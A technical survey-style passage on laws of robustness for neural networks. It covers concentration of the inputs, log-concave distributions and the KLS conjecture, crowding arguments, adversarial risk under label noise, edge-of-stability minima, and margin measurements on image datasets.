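Isoperimetry bounds the probability that a single fixed function matches n coin flips by about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. With exponential concentration, the same argument gives only exp(−n√d/L). A union bound over a class F then requires L to be at least about n√d/log|F|, which is lower than the isoperimetric bound of √(nd/log|F|) whenever log|F| is larger than n. Bubeck and Sellke had noted that a weaker law of this form was available.

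In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, from November 2026, Peter proved that the stronger law survives for models that are not too large. The size of the model enters through Q, which is roughly p times a logarithm. Leaving out constants, the minimum Lipschitz constants for fitting ε below the noise level are:

| Concentration of the inputs | Size of the model | Minimum L |
|---|---|---|
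| Gaussian (isoperimetry) | any | ε √(nd/(cQ)) |
| Exponential | Q ≤ 61n | ε √(nd/(cQ)) |
| Exponential | Q > 61n | ε (n/Q) √(d/c) |

The last bound is lower than the first by a factor of order √(n/Q). The size of the model matters because the proof must rule out e^Q functions at once. To fit noise, a function's deviations from its average must add up to about εn over the training points. If L is large enough for typical deviations to be of order ε, the sum of n independent terms behaves much like a Gaussian variable, and heavy tails hardly affect it. For a very large class, the proof must rule out functions with a much smaller L. Such a function can fit the noise only if it deviates unusually far at most of the training points, and exponential tails make that far more likely than Gaussian tails do.

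The same result, with the same limit of 61n, holds for tails between the two types, which fall like exp(−t^α) for some α between 1 and 2.

The limit on Q is restrictive in practice. If WJ, the size of the parameter region multiplied by the sensitivity to the parameters, is 1,000,000, each parameter adds about 18 to Q, and the stronger law covers at most about 3.4 parameters per training example. The networks that memorised random CIFAR10 labels had 24 to 35 parameters per training example.

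### A Laplace example with a real loss

Peter also showed that the weaker law cannot be improved for all distributions and all model sizes. The counterexample has coin-flip labels and independent Laplace coordinates with scale 1/√d. For a perfect fit, it works as follows:

1. For each coordinate j, the class contains one function. It rises in proportion to xⱼ and levels off at −1 and +1 once |xⱼ| reaches θ/√d, where θ is a large number. Its Lipschitz constant is √d/θ.
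2. This function memorises the labels if, at every training point, xⱼ has the same sign as the label and a size of at least θ/√d. The probability of this is (½ exp(−θ))ⁿ.
3. With about exp(2θn) coordinates, at least one of them almost certainly has this property.
4. The logarithm of the number of functions is about 2θn, so Q is also about 2θn, and L is about 2n√d/Q. Apart from constants, this equals the minimum in the last row of the table.

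With Gaussian coordinates, the probability in step 2 would be roughly exp(−θ²n/2), and exp(2θn) coordinates would be far too few.

The proof of the counterexample requires Q to be more than 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times n, and the dimension grows exponentially with Q. For 50,000 training points, the number of dimensions would have trillions of digits. It is an open question whether the stronger law holds when Q/n is between 61 and 2²⁸, a range that includes most overparameterised networks. It is also open whether a similar loss can occur in a moderate number of dimensions, where the candidate functions would have to share coordinates.

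For an overparameterised model, the proven lower bound on Q for a smooth fit therefore depends on the tails of the input distribution. When L is of order 1, the bound is about nd under isoperimetry but only about n√d under exponential concentration. For 50,000 examples with 784 coordinates each, it falls from about 39 million (784 per example) to 1.4 million (28 per example).

The lower guarantee does not mean that 1.4 million parameters are enough. Laplace inputs in high dimensions are typically about 2 apart, so one bump per training point gives a smooth fit with about nd parameters. No known construction achieves this with n√d parameters in 784 dimensions, and the number needed for such inputs lies somewhere between n√d and nd. The bound on L is also weak because of its constants. For Laplace inputs and a perfect fit, the bound without a limit on Q is L ≥ (√d/384) × n/(n+Q). Below about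 150,000 dimensions, this is always less than 1, so it adds nothing to the L of about 1 already required by the distances between inputs with opposite labels.

### Log-concave inputs

Applying these results requires knowing which distributions have exponential concentration with a moderate c. One large family with this property is the log-concave distributions, whose density has the form exp(−V(x)) for a convex function V. It includes Gaussians, products of Laplace distributions and the uniform distribution on any convex body. It excludes mixtures of distant clusters, because a log-concave density cannot have two separate peaks.

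Exponential concentration follows from a Poincaré inequality, which bounds the variance of a function by its average squared slope:

Var f ≤ C_P × E ‖∇f‖²

The Poincaré constant C_P is the smallest number for which the Poincaré inequality holds for all suitable functions f. A linear function with slope 1 has the same variance as the inputs in one direction, so C_P is at least the largest variance in any direction. Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits conjectured in 1995 that for log-concave distributions C_P is at most a constant times this variance, with the same constant in every dimension. Their conjecture is equivalent to a geometric statement about the ratio of a cut's area to the volume of the smaller piece when a convex body is cut in two. The smallest ratio a flat cut can achieve is within a constant factor of the smallest ratio for cuts of any shape.

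The conjecture is that C_P is below a universal constant for inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Earlier bounds grew with the dimension d, but improved from order d in 1995 to √d, then to log d in 2023 and √(log d) in 2026 (Li and Zadik, 2026, *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation*). In October 2026, three separate works proved the conjecture.

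One of the three is Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026), *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*. The proof reweights the distribution by exp(z·x) and bounds how quickly the average of any function can change with z. It then uses a criterion from Song and Zhang, who also proved the conjecture, to turn this into a bound on C_P. Bizeul and colleagues credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs and ideas in their paper. The third work, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures*, gives the explicit bound C_P ≤ 25.

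A simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to d dimensions, shows the difference from older bounds. A classical bound on C_P for convex bodies is the squared diameter divided by π². For a regular simplex in 784 dimensions, scaled to have variance 1 in every direction, this is about 125,000. The bound is large because the corners are very far apart, but C_P depends on where most of the volume is, and hardly any of it is near the corners.

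Peter uses the theorem for log-concave inputs whose variance is at most κ/d in every direction, where κ = 1 for the standard Gaussian example. These inputs have exponential concentration with c at most 9κ times the universal constant, or 225κ if that constant is 25. Before the conjecture was settled, the best published bound gave a c that grew with log d. This lowered the minimum L by a factor of √(log d), which is about 2.6 for d = 784, so the improvement in the law is modest. For all log-concave inputs with this scaling, models with Q up to 61n now have the same minimum L as for Gaussian inputs, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the dimension. Some restriction on Q is still necessary, because the Laplace counterexample is log-concave.

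For some log-concave inputs, however, the full law holds at every model size. Bizeul conjectured that if a log-concave distribution's tails in every direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance K², the distribution satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with a constant of order K². This inequality is stronger than Poincaré's and implies isoperimetry, so all smooth functions of the inputs have Gaussian-type tails too. Li and Zadik proved a bound that is larger by a factor of d^(1/4), and they mention that OpenAI announced a proof of the conjectured bound on October 6, 2026, in parallel work. Under the conjectured bound, log-concave inputs with K² = κ/d satisfy isoperimetry with c of order κ, so stable memorisation again takes about nd parameters. Checking the tails of log-concave inputs one direction at a time is then enough to tell whether they have this property. The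 Laplace example fails the check along each coordinate.

Clusters and heavy tails can also occur together, and Peter lists mixtures whose components have only exponential concentration as an open problem.

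## Any bounded inputs, and inputs of low dimension

Suppose we know only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. Images meet this condition after rescaling, because pixel values have a fixed range. The law of robustness then loses its factor d, and the remaining bound cannot show that memorising random labels makes a function unstable. A second argument, based on how many separated points fit into the ball, does show this, but only in low dimension.

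### Three tail bounds

The difference comes from the bound on how often f(x) is far from its average. For a function f with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L, on a region of diameter D, three bounds are available:

| Bound | Probability of a deviation of t or more is at most | Improves on Hoeffding's bound if |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 2 exp(−t²/2) | |
| Bounded range | 2 exp(−2t²/(D²L²)) | L < 2/D |
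| Isoperimetry, constant c | 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) | L < √(d/c) |

The bounded-range bound uses smoothness only to limit the range of f to DL, and has no factor d. In the unit ball with L = 1 and t = 1, it gives 1.21, the same as Hoeffding's bound. This is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the same L and t, isoperimetry with d = 1,000 and c = 1 gives about 10⁻²¹⁷.

Von Berg and colleagues explain why a useful bound must be stronger than Hoeffding's when L is 1 or more. Under a law of robustness, every function in the class that fits has L above some threshold, which is informative only if the class is likely to contain a function that fits. Hoeffding's bound already rules out a fit by very small classes, whether or not their functions are smooth. If the bound that uses L is no stronger, the law applies only to classes in which no function fits.

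They also trained networks of five widths to separate 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs with a flat boundary, and repeated this with increasing variance, which raises c. When c was small, class stability rose with width and then levelled off. When c was large, this pattern disappeared and stability fell in the widest networks. This is weak evidence about the law for two reasons. The labels had no noise, so the law imposes no restriction. A larger variance also increases all distances along with c, so the highest achievable stability goes up.

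### The law without isoperimetry

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, repeated Bubeck and Sellke's proof with a bounded-range bound. For any distribution on the unit ball and a large enough sample, with probability at least 1 − δ every function that fits ε below the noise level has

L ≥ (ε/32) √( n / (p log(36WJ/ε) + log(2/δ)) )

where W and J are again the size of the parameter region and the sensitivity to the parameters. Apart from constants and logarithms, the minimum is √(n/p) instead of √(nd/p).

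Wu and colleagues suggest that about n parameters may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and they mention that models with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR10. A weaker lower bound does not show that smaller models suffice, and for Gaussian inputs Bubeck and Sellke's law still requires about nd parameters. But a law that covers all bounded inputs cannot include the factor d, because a smooth fit is possible with about ten parameters per example when the inputs are drawn from a fixed list of well-separated points.

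For coin-flip labels, the new law adds nothing. A model needs a complexity of about nε²/1,000 to fit ε below the noise level at all. Peter derived this requirement, up to constants, as did Wu and colleagues. Putting this value under the square root cancels ε and gives a minimum L of about 1. But any function that equals +1 at one point in the unit ball and −1 at another already has L of at least 1, because the two points are at most 2 apart.

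Wu and colleagues also present their law as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with moderate weights. But for k neurons it gives a minimum of only √(n/(kd)), a factor of √d below the conjectured one.

### Too many points in a small space

The second argument does not involve parameters. Suppose f equals the coin-flip label at each of n training points in the unit ball.

1. Two training points with opposite labels are at least 2/L apart, because f changes by 2 between them.
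2. Cover the ball with N smaller balls of diameter just under 2/L. In d dimensions, about (1 + 2L)ᵈ are enough.
3. All training points in the same small ball must then have the same label. For coin flips, the probability of this is at most 2^(N−n).
4. A fit is therefore almost impossible unless N is at least about n, which requires L ≥ (n^(1/d) − 1)/2, approximately.

This holds for every function, however many parameters the model has, and for every distribution on the ball. Its strength depends on the dimension:

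| Dimension d | n^(1/d) for n = 50,000 | Minimum L from the argument | Examples that force L above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 224 | 111 | about 450 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 40 | 1.31 | 0.16 | 10⁵³ |
| 3,072 | 1.004 | 0.002 | 10⁴⁰⁶² |

Since L has to be at least 1 anyway, crowding adds nothing for 50,000 examples in ten or more dimensions.

Wu and colleagues proved a version for partial fits, in which L must be at least of order ε n^(1/d) for d ≥ 3. Their proof counts smooth functions. Once we know the approximate value of f in one small ball, its value in a neighbouring ball can differ only by a small step up or down, so for N balls there are roughly 2ᴺ distinguishable functions. The logarithm of this number is about N, whatever the number of parameters, which gives a Rademacher complexity of order L/n^(1/d). Because the constants are large, the theorem's lower bound on L in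 three dimensions exceeds 1 only for more than about 5 billion examples, even for a perfect fit to coin flips.

No lower bound on L that holds for every set of n points can grow faster than n^(1/d), because n points can be placed in the ball at least n^(−1/d) apart, and any labels on them then extend to a function with L at most 2n^(1/d). Random points usually include some much closer pairs. Among 50,000 uniform points in a disc of radius 1, the closest pair with opposite labels is typically about 0.00004 apart, so an exact fit needs an L of about 50,000.

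Crowding helps generalisation. The class of all functions with Lipschitz constant L has a small Rademacher complexity once n is well above Lᵈ, so a generalisation bound holds for models of any size. If we ignore constants, the complexity for 50,000 examples is about 0.03L in three dimensions but 0.76L in 40. Wu and colleagues also proved a converse. If n is below half of (4L)ᵈ, any training procedure that returns functions with Lipschitz constant L has an expected squared error at least ¼ above the noise level on some bounded distribution.

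### The dimension of the data

The relevant dimension is that of the set containing the inputs, and it can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) uses the doubling dimension, which is log₂ λ, where λ is the smallest number such that every ball in the set can be covered by λ balls of half its radius. A curve without too many bends has a small doubling dimension, even if each of its points has 3,072 coordinates.

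They proved that functions with Lipschitz constant L can fit every labelling, with values of at least γ on one side and at most −γ on the other, for at most

(L × diameter / γ)^(doubling dimension)

points. The proof is the first step of the crowding argument, since all the points must be at least 2γ/L apart. *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds of this order for a class of regular d-dimensional spaces, so the count is correct up to constants.

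The resulting bound on the population error of a function that fits all its training labels falls almost as fast as 1/n once n exceeds this number of points. With L × diameter = 2, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, Gottlieb and colleagues' bound is about 54% in dimension 1 and above 100% in dimension 2, so it is useful only with far more data.

Real inputs may lie near a low-dimensional set but not exactly on it. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) covers this case. If the training points are at an average distance of η from such a set, moving them onto it changes the correlation of f with random labels by at most Lη, so the bound for the low-dimensional set applies with Lη added.

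### Coin flips on an interval

In one dimension, crowding also rules out stable yes-or-no classifiers. Suppose n training points are uniformly distributed on an interval of length 1 and labelled by coin flips. About half of all neighbouring pairs have opposite labels, so any classifier that fits the labels changes its answer at least about n/2 times.

Its class stability S is therefore tiny. On average, the nearest training point labelled +1 is about 1/n from an input x, and so is the nearest one labelled −1. The classifier gives one of these two points a different label from x, so the margin at x is at most the larger of the two distances, which averages 1.5/n. With 50,000 points, no classifier that memorises the labels can have an S above about 0.00003.

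In high dimensions, a classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except very close to the points labelled −1 has a large S. On the interval, its S is only about 1/n, slightly more than the nearest-neighbour rule's 0.94/n.

For a real-valued function, the closest pair of points with opposite labels determines how steep the function must be. On the interval, that pair is typically about 2/n² apart, so L has to be about n², or 2.5 billion for 50,000 points.

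### Crowding and concentration

Crowding restricts every function, but only when n is exponentially large in the dimension. Isoperimetry restricts only function classes of limited size, and this restriction becomes stronger as the dimension grows.

Peter points out that neither lower bound on L is always the stronger one. For 10 billion points spread evenly over a ball in ten dimensions, the isoperimetric law permits L of order 1 once the model has about 100 billion parameters, but the crowding argument requires L to be at least 4.5 for a model of any size. With 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, crowding imposes no restriction, which leaves only the isoperimetric bound, and that depends on the size of the model.

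Inputs drawn from a fixed list of separated points in high dimensions avoid both obstacles.

### Fitted label noise and adversarial risk

Crowding also affects classifiers that fit mostly correct labels. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) showed that a classifier can fit noisy labels exactly and still approach the best possible accuracy as n grows. But if every region of a bounded domain has some label noise, misclassified inputs eventually lie arbitrarily close to every point. Their total probability tends to zero, so a random new input is rarely misclassified, but a small deliberate change can turn any input into a misclassified one.

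Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, turned this into a bound for finite samples. Let f\* be the correct rule, and suppose that each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. The adversarial risk of f at radius ρ is the probability that a new input x has some point z within distance ρ at which f(z) differs from f\*(x). Choose any bounded region C, let μ(C) be its probability, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

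n ≥ ( 8N / (μ(C)η) ) log(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all n labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. The theorem assumes nothing about the model or the training method. Its proof has four steps:

1. At least one of the two true classes makes up half or more of C. Consider only the inputs in that class.
2. Discard every ball that contains less than a share 1/(2N) of them. The remaining balls still contain at least half.
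3. With n this large, each remaining ball almost certainly contains a mislabelled training point of the class.
4. Every input of the class in such a ball is within ρ of that point, where f gives the wrong answer. Half of a half of μ(C) is μ(C)/4.

With coin-flip labels, each dense ball soon contains training points with both labels. Any classifier that fits these points then has a margin of at most ρ on at least half of the inputs in C.

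The number of examples required depends heavily on the distribution. With η = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, it is about 79,000 for an interval of length 1, and about 12 million for a unit square if we measure distance by the largest change in any coordinate. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that inputs filling a 784-dimensional cube would require about 10⁷⁸⁴ examples at ρ = 0.2.

A dense cluster of inputs can make the required number of examples small again. Suppose 20% of the inputs fall in a cube of side ρ and the rest are spread over the large cube. One ball covers the small cube, so with η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 2,100 examples guarantee an adversarial risk of 5% in any dimension.

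No general theorem can avoid the exponential growth. Paleka and Sanyal prove this with an example in which inputs are uniform on the sphere and the correct rule outputs 1 only where the first coordinate exceeds ½. A classifier that follows this rule except at the mislabelled training points fits 1.01ᵈ examples, and for ρ below ¼ its adversarial risk tends to zero as d grows. For d = 3,072, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion. The correct rule is nearly constant, since almost all of the sphere has a first coordinate below ½. If the two classes were equally common, most inputs in high dimensions would lie close to the true boundary, and the risk would be high even without noise.

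Crowding therefore does not explain why networks trained on noisy image labels are so vulnerable. In CIFAR10 experiments that Paleka and Sanyal cite, adversarial error reached 80% both with 70% label noise at ρ = 0.001 and with 10% noise at ρ = 0.004. If N grew like (1/ρ)ᵏ, then 4ᵏ ≈ 7 and the dimension k would be about 1.4, which is unrealistically low for photographs. Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the kinds of function networks tend to learn make the effect of noise worse.

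It also matters which labels are wrong. If errors occur only in rare, scattered subpopulations, a classifier can fit them while changing its predictions on few other inputs. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit CIFAR10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong. The networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, and more robust than networks that had fitted the same share of random errors.

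## Networks at which gradient descent can settle

Even if a function that fits random labels exists, training may be unable to stay at it. One obstacle is the step size of gradient descent, which is why one meaning of "stable" concerns small displacements of the parameters. Whether a network that is stable in this sense can memorise random labels also depends on where the inputs lie.

### The step size limits the curvature

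Suppose the training loss near a minimum is ½aθ², where θ is the distance of a single parameter from its best value and a is the curvature. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηa. If a is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves the parameter across the minimum to a point farther away. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a quadratic loss with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. In the steep direction, a step size of 0.09 gives a factor of −0.8, and gradient descent converges. A step size of 0.11 gives a factor of −1.2, and gradient descent diverges.

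"Curvature" here means the second derivative of a network's training loss in the direction where it is largest (the top eigenvalue of the Hessian matrix). If we approximate the loss by a quadratic, gradient descent with step size η can stay near a minimum exactly when this curvature is at most 2/η. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the curvature tended to rise during training until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. During this phase, which they call the edge of stability, the loss fluctuated but fell in the long run. With extremely small steps, the curvature of one image network rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200.

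The theorems below cover every parameter setting with curvature at most 2/η, whether or not gradient descent would find it.

### Why the limit is weak at the edge of the data

The theorems concern ReLU networks with one hidden layer of any width, trained with squared error. For each neuron, let u be the unit vector in the direction in which its output rises, t the offset of its hyperplane, and a its slope, including the output weight. The neuron fires (its ReLU is above zero) where u·x > t.

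If the network fits its labels exactly, the curvature is the largest average squared change in its outputs per unit of movement in the parameters. When a steep neuron fires on many training points, a small change to its weights alters many outputs at once, so the curvature is high. When it fires on only one of n points, just one term in the average changes. The curvature limit therefore restricts a weighted sum of slopes:

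Σₖ |aₖ| g(uₖ, tₖ) ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1) √(2 × training loss)

Here R is the largest length of an input, and the training loss is half the mean squared error. The weight g(u, t) is the smaller of two values, one for each side of the hyperplane. For the side where the neuron fires, the value is

P(u·x > t)² × E[ u·x − t | u·x > t ] × √( 1 + ‖E[ x | u·x > t ]‖² )

with probabilities and averages taken over the training inputs. The first factor is the squared share of inputs on that side, and the second is their average distance from the hyperplane. Both are small if the hyperplane cuts off only a few points at the edge of the data. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, a kink at 0.9 can be about 800 times as steep as a kink at 0 and contribute the same amount to the sum.

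Mulayoff and colleagues proved the bound in one dimension for networks that fit their labels exactly. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (Nacson, Mulayoff and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many dimensions. Larger steps lower the right-hand side of the bound, so the function must be smoother where the data are dense.

### In one dimension, stable networks cannot memorise noise

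*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers n evenly spaced inputs on an interval, with Gaussian noise as labels. Neighbouring inputs are about 2/n apart, so a function that fits the noise needs slopes of order n, and its slope changes by a similar amount at most inputs. The weighted sum is therefore of order n². Gradient descent can stay at such a function only if the step size η is at most of order 1/n², however many neurons the network has. For coin-flip labels on 1,000 inputs between −1 and 1, the same calculation gives a maximum step size of about 0.00003.

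Qiao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the network fit the data exactly, which allowed them to prove a generalisation bound. For a fixed step size and a network of any width, the gap between training and population error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The bound covers only the interior of the data, because g vanishes at the two ends.

### Neural shattering in a ball

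In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, where g is tiny. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs spread uniformly over the unit ball in d dimensions. Near the surface, g shrinks like (1 − |t|)^(d+2), where 1 − |t| is a hyperplane's distance from the surface. Halving that distance divides g by about 8 in one dimension and about 4,000 in ten.

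They proved that the generalisation gap still tends to zero, at a rate of at least n^(−1/(2d+2)), but that no guarantee covering all stable networks can be better than n^(−2/(d+1)). In ten dimensions, halving the guaranteed gap takes about 4 million times as many examples at the first rate and 45 times as many at the second. For networks trained with weight decay, a known bound is of order n^(−1/4), so halving it takes only 16 times as many examples in any dimension.

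The proof of the lower limit uses caps, the pieces that hyperplanes cut off at the surface of a ball. A high-dimensional ball can hold exponentially many non-overlapping caps. A neuron that fires only in one cap can be very steep with little effect on whether gradient descent can settle at the network, and a network can combine many such neurons. Liang and colleagues call this pattern neural shattering, and they also found it in trained networks. They fitted 512 noisy examples of a linear rule in ten dimensions with a step size of 0.9. After training, each neuron fired on at most about 10% of the inputs, with large weights, and the mean squared error was about 1.1, close to the noise variance of 1. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the error was 0.055. The two runs differed in both settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of either.

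### Moving the inputs towards the surface

Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026) asked which input distributions make shattering easy in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*. They use the half-space depth of a point, which is the smallest share of the inputs on one side of any hyperplane through it. A neuron whose hyperplane passes through a region of depth at least T has at least a share T of the inputs on each side, so its weight g cannot be tiny. The curvature limit therefore controls the network in the deep region, and a standard generalisation bound applies there. For the remaining inputs, they assume the worst case and add the probability of those inputs to the bound. Lowering T reduces that probability but weakens the control in the deep region, and the best T balances the two.

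They applied this to a family of distributions on the unit ball that look the same in every direction. A parameter α determines how close the inputs are to the surface, since the share of inputs within a distance ε of it is ε^α. In five dimensions, the theorems give these rates, up to constants and logarithms:

| α | Share of inputs within 0.1 of the surface | Guaranteed rate for the gap | Fastest rate any guarantee could have |
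|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001% | n^(−0.14) | n^(−0.71) |
| 1.5 | 3% | n^(−0.09) | n^(−0.43) |
| 0.3 | 50% | n^(−0.03) | n^(−0.13) |
| 0.1 | 79% | n^(−0.01) | n^(−0.05) |

The last column applies to all functions with a bounded weighted sum of slopes. Both rates get worse as the inputs move outwards, but they are far apart, and Liang and colleagues say their upper bounds are not tight. In their experiments with these four values of α, the error of trained networks also fell faster with n when α was larger.

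### Inputs on a few low-dimensional subspaces

In the other main theorem, the inputs come from J balls of dimension m, each in its own flat subspace of the d-dimensional space. The gap is then at most of order

J^(4/m) n^(−1/(2m+4)) + J/√n

up to logarithms and a constant that may depend on d. The exponent of n depends on m instead of d. On one subspace, only the part of a neuron's direction that lies in the subspace affects its output, so the neuron behaves like one with m-dimensional inputs. If the subspace is a line, each hyperplane meets it in a single point, and most of these kinks have many inputs on both sides. The other subspaces cannot make g much smaller, because a component with a share q of the inputs keeps g at or above q²/√2 times its value for that component alone.

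The bound is useful only for enormous samples. For 20 lines, J^(4/m) is 160,000, so even if all other constants are 1, the bound drops below 1 only after about 10³¹ examples. The experiments give better evidence for the effect. With inputs on 20 lines, the error fell at nearly the same rate in 10, 50, 100 and 500 dimensions.

Liang and colleagues also compared inputs on 20 lines with inputs on a sphere, using 2,000 examples in 50 dimensions, label noise of variance 1 and a step size η of 0.4. In both runs the curvature oscillated around 2/η = 5. On the sphere, the network memorised the noise, ending with a mean squared error of 1.02 against the true rule, and most of its neurons fired on fewer than 10% of the inputs. On the lines, the error was 0.07, and many neurons fired on 10% to 40% of the inputs.

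### One neuron per point on the sphere

On the sphere every point has depth zero, and stable networks can fit any labels. Liang and colleagues prove this with an explicit network for n distinct points x₁, …, xₙ of length 1 and labels y₁, …, yₙ between −D and D:

1. For each point xₖ with a nonzero label, add a neuron that points in the direction xₖ.
2. Let ρₖ be the largest inner product of xₖ with any other training point. It is below 1, because the points are distinct. Choose an offset bₖ between ρₖ and 1, such as the midpoint. The neuron's input is then 1 − bₖ at xₖ and negative at every other training point, so it fires only on xₖ.
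3. Set the output weight to yₖ/(1 − bₖ). The network's output at xₖ is now exactly yₖ.
4. Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and offset by the size of its output weight, and replace the output weight with its sign. The function stays the same, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by that number.

The curvature is easy to compute because no two examples share a neuron. After step 4, the gradient of the output at xₖ with respect to the k-th neuron's parameters has squared length yₖ² + 2. The loss averages over n examples, so the curvature is at most (D² + 2)/n. Adding a trainable constant to the output affects all examples at once and raises this bound to 1 + (D² + 2)/n.

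For 2,000 coin-flip labels, the curvature bound is 1.0015, so gradient descent can stay at this network with any step size up to about 1.99. No generalisation bound based on curvature alone can hold for networks this wide when the inputs lie on the sphere.

The construction needs only that, for each training point, some hyperplane separates it from all the others. In one dimension, only the two endpoints can be separated this way. But 50,000 points drawn uniformly from a 1,000-dimensional ball are almost certainly all far apart and within 0.02 of the surface, so the same neurons memorise their labels with equally low curvature. This is consistent with a gap that tends to zero in the ball, because the guaranteed rate is useful only when n is exponentially large in d.

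### Flat networks and smooth functions

On the sphere, a function that memorises random labels smoothly needs about nd parameters. The network above has that many, since for coin-flip labels it has n neurons with d + 2 parameters each, plus the output constant. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) state in the preprint of *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that their memorising networks need a width of at least order n, whereas their upper bounds hold for any width. The two results are therefore consistent.

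A single network can satisfy both kinds of stability. Setting every offset to ¾ gives Shmalo's smooth memoriser, which has a Lipschitz constant below 5 on the sphere if the training points are nearly perpendicular. After the rescaling in step 4, its curvature is at most 1 + 3/n for coin-flip labels.

However, a network with low curvature can still be steep. If two training points on the sphere are 0.01 apart, the midpoint offset gives each of their neurons a slope of about 40,000 (about 280 for movements along the sphere), but the bound on the curvature stays the same. Each neuron's contribution to the weighted sum doesn't change either, because the slope grows like 1/(1 − bₖ) and g shrinks like 1 − bₖ. A flat network with fewer than n neurons would not contradict the law of robustness, since it could be steep. The construction leaves open whether such networks can memorise random labels.

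Smoothness doesn't imply low curvature either, because many parameter settings can produce the same function. If we multiply each neuron's incoming weights and offset by 1,000 and divide its output weight by 1,000, every prediction and margin stays the same. With 50,000 coin-flip labels, this rescaling raises the curvature from about 1 to about 21, and gradient descent can stay at the new setting only with a step size below 0.1.

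### Cross-entropy and mislabelled images

The one-dimensional result depends on squared error. Qiao and Wang (2025) studied the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* For any labels of −1 and +1 on n evenly spaced inputs, they constructed a network whose output is γ times the label at every training point and whose curvature is at most of order (n²γ + 1)e^(−γ). With 1,000 inputs and γ = 30, this is about 0.000003, ignoring constants. The logistic loss is almost flat where predictions are confident and correct, so a network can reduce its curvature by scaling up its outputs. However, they also proved generalisation bounds for networks with limited weights and, under further assumptions, for flat networks in the region where the true labels are uncertain.

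Training at the edge of stability can also speed up the fitting of wrong labels. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, 2026) trained networks with squared error to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR10 images. When the curvature reached 2/η, they split each run in two and halved the step size η in one branch to move it away from the edge. The branch that stayed at the edge fitted mislabelled and artificially distorted images faster, and typical images more slowly. With cross-entropy, it fitted only the mislabelled images faster. They also report preliminary evidence that staying at the edge improves adversarial robustness when the unusual images lie near the decision boundary.

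## Measurements on image data

The laws of robustness apply to networks that fit noisy labels on inputs whose distribution has known properties. Most experiments with image networks use clean labels, and the distribution of photographs is unknown, so these experiments test the laws only indirectly. A few experiments use random or partly random labels, and these give the clearest evidence of how memorising affects stability.

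### Estimating the margin

Computing a network's class stability S or Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, as von Berg and colleagues note, so experiments rely on estimates. The most common method is an adversarial attack, which searches for a small change to the image that alters the prediction. If the attack succeeds with a change of length r, the margin is at most r. If it fails, the margin may be large, or the search may have missed a nearby point on the decision boundary.

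An estimate that takes less computation divides the gap between the network's two highest scores by an upper bound on L, such as the product of the norms of the weight matrices. Up to a constant factor, the true margin is at least this large, and it can be much larger because the product often overestimates L. Von Berg and colleagues compare their normalised co-stability with a similar ratio in a 2017 generalisation bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky.

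### Margins with true and random labels

*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) used normalised scores to compare a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels. Both fitted their training data completely and could reach a similar training loss. Once the weights were rescaled to a fixed norm, the margin was much smaller for the random labels. A network can reduce the cross-entropy loss by separating the classes better or by scaling up its weights, and the network trained on random labels could reduce it only by scaling up its weights.

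The regions that a network assigns to each class also shrink when it is trained on random labels. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) cut random flat slices through the space of images and measured how many dimensions a slice needs to typically meet a region where the network confidently predicts a chosen class. A network trained on shuffled CIFAR10 labels needed slices of clearly higher dimension than one trained on the true labels, so its confident regions had a lower dimension. This measurement describes the shape of the regions but not the distance from a typical image to the boundary.

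Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, measured the distance from training images to the decision boundary on CIFAR10 and MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They gave wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training images and 10% of the CIFAR10 ones, then trained networks of increasing size until nearly all of them fitted the training set. For each of 10,000 correctly classified training images, they searched for the nearest point where the predicted class ties with another class, with a separate search for each of the nine other classes. This took about 9 million searches per dataset.

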